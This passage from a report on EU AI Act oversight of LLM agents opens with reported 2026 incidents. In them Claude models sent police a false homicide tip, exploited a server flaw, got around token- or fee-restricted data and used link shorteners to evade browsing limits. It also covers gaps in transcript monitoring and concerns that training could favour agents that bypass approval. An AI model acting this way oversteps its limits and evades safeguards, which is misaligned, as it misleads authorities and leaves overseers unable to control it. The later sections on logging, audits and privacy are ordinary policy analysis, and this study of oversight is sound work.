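The October 2026 cases also show how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed when nobody has to approve it. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic acknowledged that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

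Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. A rule requiring approval for every submission to an outside website would have covered the false tip without anyone having to foresee it.

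The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable". The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic was lucky, since its own oversight had not stopped the submission.

Part of the delay came from the order in which Anthropic reviewed its transcripts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases were found in a transcript review that began in July. The review first covered cybersecurity tests and severe incidents, and only later turned to less serious actions on real websites. This order is reasonable for a company with limited time, but it can leave a minor incident undiscovered for months.

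Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo notes that Anthropic does not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how common the incidents were.

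Searching more transcripts can still miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. Staff found it only in August, while preparing material for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

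Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. A person would need about 87 working years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript, so at this scale people can review only what software selects. The result is reassuring about severe incidents, but it depends on what the first scan looked for and on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

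These were tests and internal uses, not high-risk systems under the AI Act, but a similar delay in detection could occur when a bank uses an agent in recruitment. If the agent sent an applicant a false reason for rejection in July and the bank discovered this in October, someone else would probably have the job. Slow detection also delays reporting to the authorities, because the Article 73 deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

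After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably. It says its new tools blocked every case it had described. This is a useful minimum, but the tools must also catch actions nobody has described yet.

### Whether agents can meet Article 14

The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy". Nannini and colleagues place agents on a range from those that ask for confirmation before every action to those that carry out whole tasks alone. An agent that screens applicants therefore has to meet the same requirements as a simple CV screener.

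They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour during use, for example because it stores memories or adapts to feedback. If nobody can trace the change, the provider cannot show that the agent in use still behaves like the one it assessed. The overseer has a similar problem under Article 14(4)(a), because their knowledge of the agent's limitations may be out of date. Drift also raises the question of when a change exceeds the adaptation the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification of the system.

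Nannini and colleagues also see a risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, produces agents that evade oversight. If asking for approval makes a task harder to finish, training that rewards only finished tasks could favour agents that bypass approval. Such an agent would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, even with a stop button and a well-trained overseer.

However, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every step, and an agent offers more chances to intervene than a single run. A provider can also restrict the agent's tools, keep its memory fixed and require approval for every action that affects an applicant. Such an agent might avoid untraceable drift altogether. Nannini and colleagues reached their conclusion about a particular kind of agent, so it does not support the claim that no agent can comply.

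But an agent can be traceable and still be too fast or complicated to oversee. A complete log of 500 steps does not help a recruiter who has two minutes to decide on the last one. The recruiter may see a rejection letter that looks sound without knowing that the agent misread a document 300 steps earlier. Approving the final action is effective only if the recruiter can check it against the CV and the bank's criteria, without having to trust the steps in between.

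Official guidance does not yet settle how much of this a provider has to ensure. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents, and its service desk described its view of them as "only preliminary". They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, expects that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

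In the meantime, they advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The bank's inventory would show which actions reach an applicant and which tools could bypass the recruiter. The bank could then remove the tools the agent does not need and test whether recruiters catch harmful requests to use the remaining ones.

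## Records that stand in for a repeatable run

Eight months after the bank fills its vacancy, an auditor asks why it interviewed an applicant whose average score of 62 was below the threshold of 65. The bank could try to replay the nine runs, which means repeating the same computation to get the same outputs. Or it could consult the record its software stored at the time, which describes the runs and the review.

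### Why a hosted run cannot be replayed

An exact replay needs the same prompt and documents, model version, settings and seed, and the same order of arithmetic. The bank can save the prompt and documents, but the rest depends largely on the LLM's developer. The developer may have withdrawn the version or may not accept a seed, and the other requests on its servers, which can change the order of arithmetic, will be different. Fu and colleagues tested models that each ran on a single processor and regard this as the best case, so a large hosted model spread over several processors may vary more. Deterministic serving would help only if the developer offered it or the bank ran an open model.

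Running the CV again can still be a useful test. Fu and colleagues cite research that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise model.

Even a perfect replay would reproduce only the model's text. It would not show whether the recruiter saw the score before reading the CV, or whether the rejection letter had already gone out. Royce Priem makes this point in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a forum discussion started by Phiri (2026) on a European Commission website. Nobody can later reconstruct what a person saw, or whether they could still intervene, unless software recorded it at the time. A good record is therefore better evidence of human oversight than a replay.

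### What Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events, in logs, throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* entry, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
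- helping the deployer monitor its operation

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a CV screener, the article doesn't mention prompts, model versions, seeds or the recruiter's name. Some of these may still be necessary. Without the model version, for example, the bank could hardly use its logs to identify a substantial modification.

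Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page gives the provider's duty, and Article 26(6) sets a nearly identical one for the deployer. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. The hypothetical bank is a provider, a deployer and a financial institution, so all these duties apply to it from December 2027.

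For a hosted model, the words "under their control" cover any logs the bank keeps of what it sends and receives. They exclude the developer's server logs unless the written agreement under Article 25(4) gives the bank access.

A six-month retention period can also be too short. If the bank takes four months to fill a vacancy and deletes each log six months after creating it, it will lose the earliest scores two months after the final decision. The auditor who asks after eight months would find nothing. The bank should start the retention period when recruitment ends and keep the relevant records longer if someone complains.

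### The two draft standards on logging

Two standards could eventually specify what to log. Both were under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundations, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects them to the AI Act and would provide the presumption of conformity, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft.

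The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* entry lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, six months before the rules apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster route that lets a standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, with comments held for the next version. If prEN 18229-1 follows this route, a comment asking for rules on LLM prompts might not affect the first edition.

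The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, not the ability to replay a run. An authority or the provider must be able to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is achievable for an LLM, but a log could meet the definition without showing what the recruiter saw. In the draft's table of contents, the heading "Natural persons involved in review" appears only under remote biometric identification.

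An event can include an expected change that does not happen, so a log could show that the bank rejected an applicant without the required review. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job may well count as irreversible, which would be another reason to keep the logs for more than six months.

The international draft covers human decisions more fully. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists inputs, outputs, decisions and annotations as possible log contents, with user overrides and screenshots among its examples. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, reports that interventions by users or operators are one of three triggers for logging. But much of the information it describes as mandatory concerns errors, such as their codes, severity and retry attempts. If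 an LLM overlooks an applicant's master's degree, it produces a normal score and no error code, so a log built around software errors would miss the event that matters most to the applicant.

### One record for one CV

A minimal log might contain only "score 62, overridden by user 07". The table shows a fuller record for the same applicant and the question each item answers. In this example, the developer returns token probabilities but does not accept a seed, and the tool requests a justification before the score.

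| Item | Question it answers | Entry for applicant 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What did the model receive? | System prompt 12; job description and degree rules as saved on 1 March 2028; full text extracted from the CV |
| Model version | Which model produced the output? | Pinned version name and the identifier returned with each run |
| Settings and seed | How did the software choose tokens? | Temperature 1; nine runs; no seed available |
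| Output | What did the model write? | Scores 58, 67, 61, 63, 60, 64, 59, 66, 60; average 62; nine full justifications; no cancelled or extra runs |
| Token probabilities | How close were the alternatives? | Five most probable tokens at every step |
| Screen | What could the recruiter see, and when? | 7 March, 10:02: CV and job criteria, score hidden. 10:09: scores and justifications |
| Human decision | Who decided what, when and why? | User 07, 10:09: shortlist. "Master's in finance on page 2. Five years in credit risk meet the experience requirement." Confirmed at 10:11 |
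| Possibility of undoing the effect | Could the decision still change the outcome? | Yes: rejection on hold, no letter sent, interview places free |

The auditor can work out what happened from this record. If the extracted text contains the master's degree but the model wrote in seven justifications that the applicant has no finance qualification, the parser worked and the model made the mistake. The recruiter chose to shortlist the applicant before seeing the score of 62, so the score cannot have influenced that choice. The override came in time because the rejection was still on hold.

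Some facts about oversight apply to every applicant, so the bank can store them once. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart is not enough evidence of oversight. It says the evidence should include the reviewer's name and authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

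The tool also needs a rule for when logging fails. The international draft requires technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. The bank's safest response is to hold all letters until logging works again.

### Near-ties and confident choices

Stored token probabilities can show an auditor whether the software nearly chose something else. Suppose the record contains these values for the score in two of the runs:

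| Run | Most probable tokens for the score |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | "58" 0.97; "57" 0.01; three others below 0.01 |
| Run 4 | "63" 0.34; "67" 0.29; "62" 0.14; "66" 0.08; "64" 0.06 |

In run 4, the score of 63 was about as likely as 67. The two passing scores on the list have a combined probability of 0.37, and the unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.09. Given the justification already written, the software would have chosen a passing score between 37% and 46% of the time. If the bank had used only this run, its decision would have depended heavily on chance.

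With nine runs, this near-tie matters much less. Changing run 4 from 63 to 67 would raise the average only from 62 to 62.4. The spread of the nine scores is a better guide to how stable the decision is than the probabilities in any one run.

An auditor who checks only the 97% for the score in run 1 can miss uncertainty earlier in the output. Suppose the model had already written that the applicant "lacks" a finance qualification, with a probability of 0.70 for "lacks" and 0.30 for "holds". The chance of following this path from "lacks" to 58 was then at most 0.70 × 0.97, or about 68%, and other close choices along the way would lower it further. The important near-tie was in the justification, and little uncertainty remained by the time the model reached the score. The bank should therefore store probabilities for the whole output, although many near-ties will be harmless, such as a choice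 between "lacks" and "has no".

The auditor also has to know which temperature the probabilities refer to. If the developer reports them at temperature 1 but the software sampled at temperature $T$, the probabilities actually used were

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $p_i$ is the reported probability of token $i$. At a temperature of 0.5, a reported split of 0.70 to 0.30 becomes 0.84 to 0.16. With only the five most probable tokens, this conversion is approximate because the sum should cover the whole vocabulary.

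A high probability still does not make a score right, since the model might give "lacks" a probability of 0.99 even though the degree is on page 2. The probabilities also do not show what the model would have written if the software had chosen a different token. If the developer hides the model's reasoning, the record will not show which token choices in that reasoning were close.

### Storage and applicants' privacy

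The text takes little space to store, even with the five most probable tokens at every step. If each of the nine outputs has 250 tokens and each stored alternative takes 20 bytes, the alternatives take about 225 kilobytes per applicant, or 135 megabytes for 600 applicants. Storing probabilities for a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at four bytes each, would take 540 gigabytes, which the extra detail would rarely justify.

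Staff time may cost more. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 600 decisions takes the recruiter five hours. The bank can save some time by having the software fill in everything except the reason.

The larger problem is applicants' privacy. The full prompt contains a CV, which may mention an illness or a child, and the nine justifications contain unflattering remarks that the applicant may never see. Removing the name does not make the record anonymous, because a list of employers and dates can identify someone.

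Collecting less data without losing evidence is hard. CEN's international draft notes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a reason to store a lot. The draft also allows limits on content and retention to protect privacy. Deleting an applicant's CV but keeping the model's score would protect the applicant's data, but it would then be impossible to check whether the model overlooked a degree.

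A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy of each CV, link the runs to it, and restrict access to people investigating a complaint or error. Each file's entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, to make later changes detectable. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the CV and the justifications together and keeps only statistics that cannot identify anyone.

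### Surveillance and clicks without judgement

The record also shows when the recruiter opened a CV, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the tool. A manager could use this to demand faster reviews, and a recruiter who fears blame may stop overriding scores, as the Polish job centre staff did.

The Act does little to protect recruiters from being monitored through the logs. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers under Article 26(7), but only that workers "will be subject to" the system. This duty may not cover the recruiter, who operates the CV screener, because the applicants are the ones subject to it. The bank should inform its recruiters anyway, and agree with their representatives not to use the logs to set individual speed targets. The bank needs to log when a recruiter opened a CV and saved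 a decision, but it doesn't need keystrokes or webcam images.

Even detailed monitoring may prove only that someone clicked, since a CV can be open for seven minutes without the recruiter reading it. In the forum discussion, Remy Wehrung expects automated agents to collect most evidence of oversight, because people cannot document every decision at scale. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that software can verify that a review step happened but cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded. Shiraki proposes recording the decision's subject, aim and reasons, along with the limits of the reviewer's authority.

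Adding fields to the record may only produce more boilerplate, especially if recruiters have a chatbot fill them in. One specific reason that an auditor can check, such as the degree on page 2 of the CV, is better evidence than four paragraphs about professional judgement. If 400 approvals all contain the sentence "CV reviewed, score appropriate", the bank has complete records but almost no evidence that anyone thought about the applicants. It would learn more from how often the recruiter catches planted errors.
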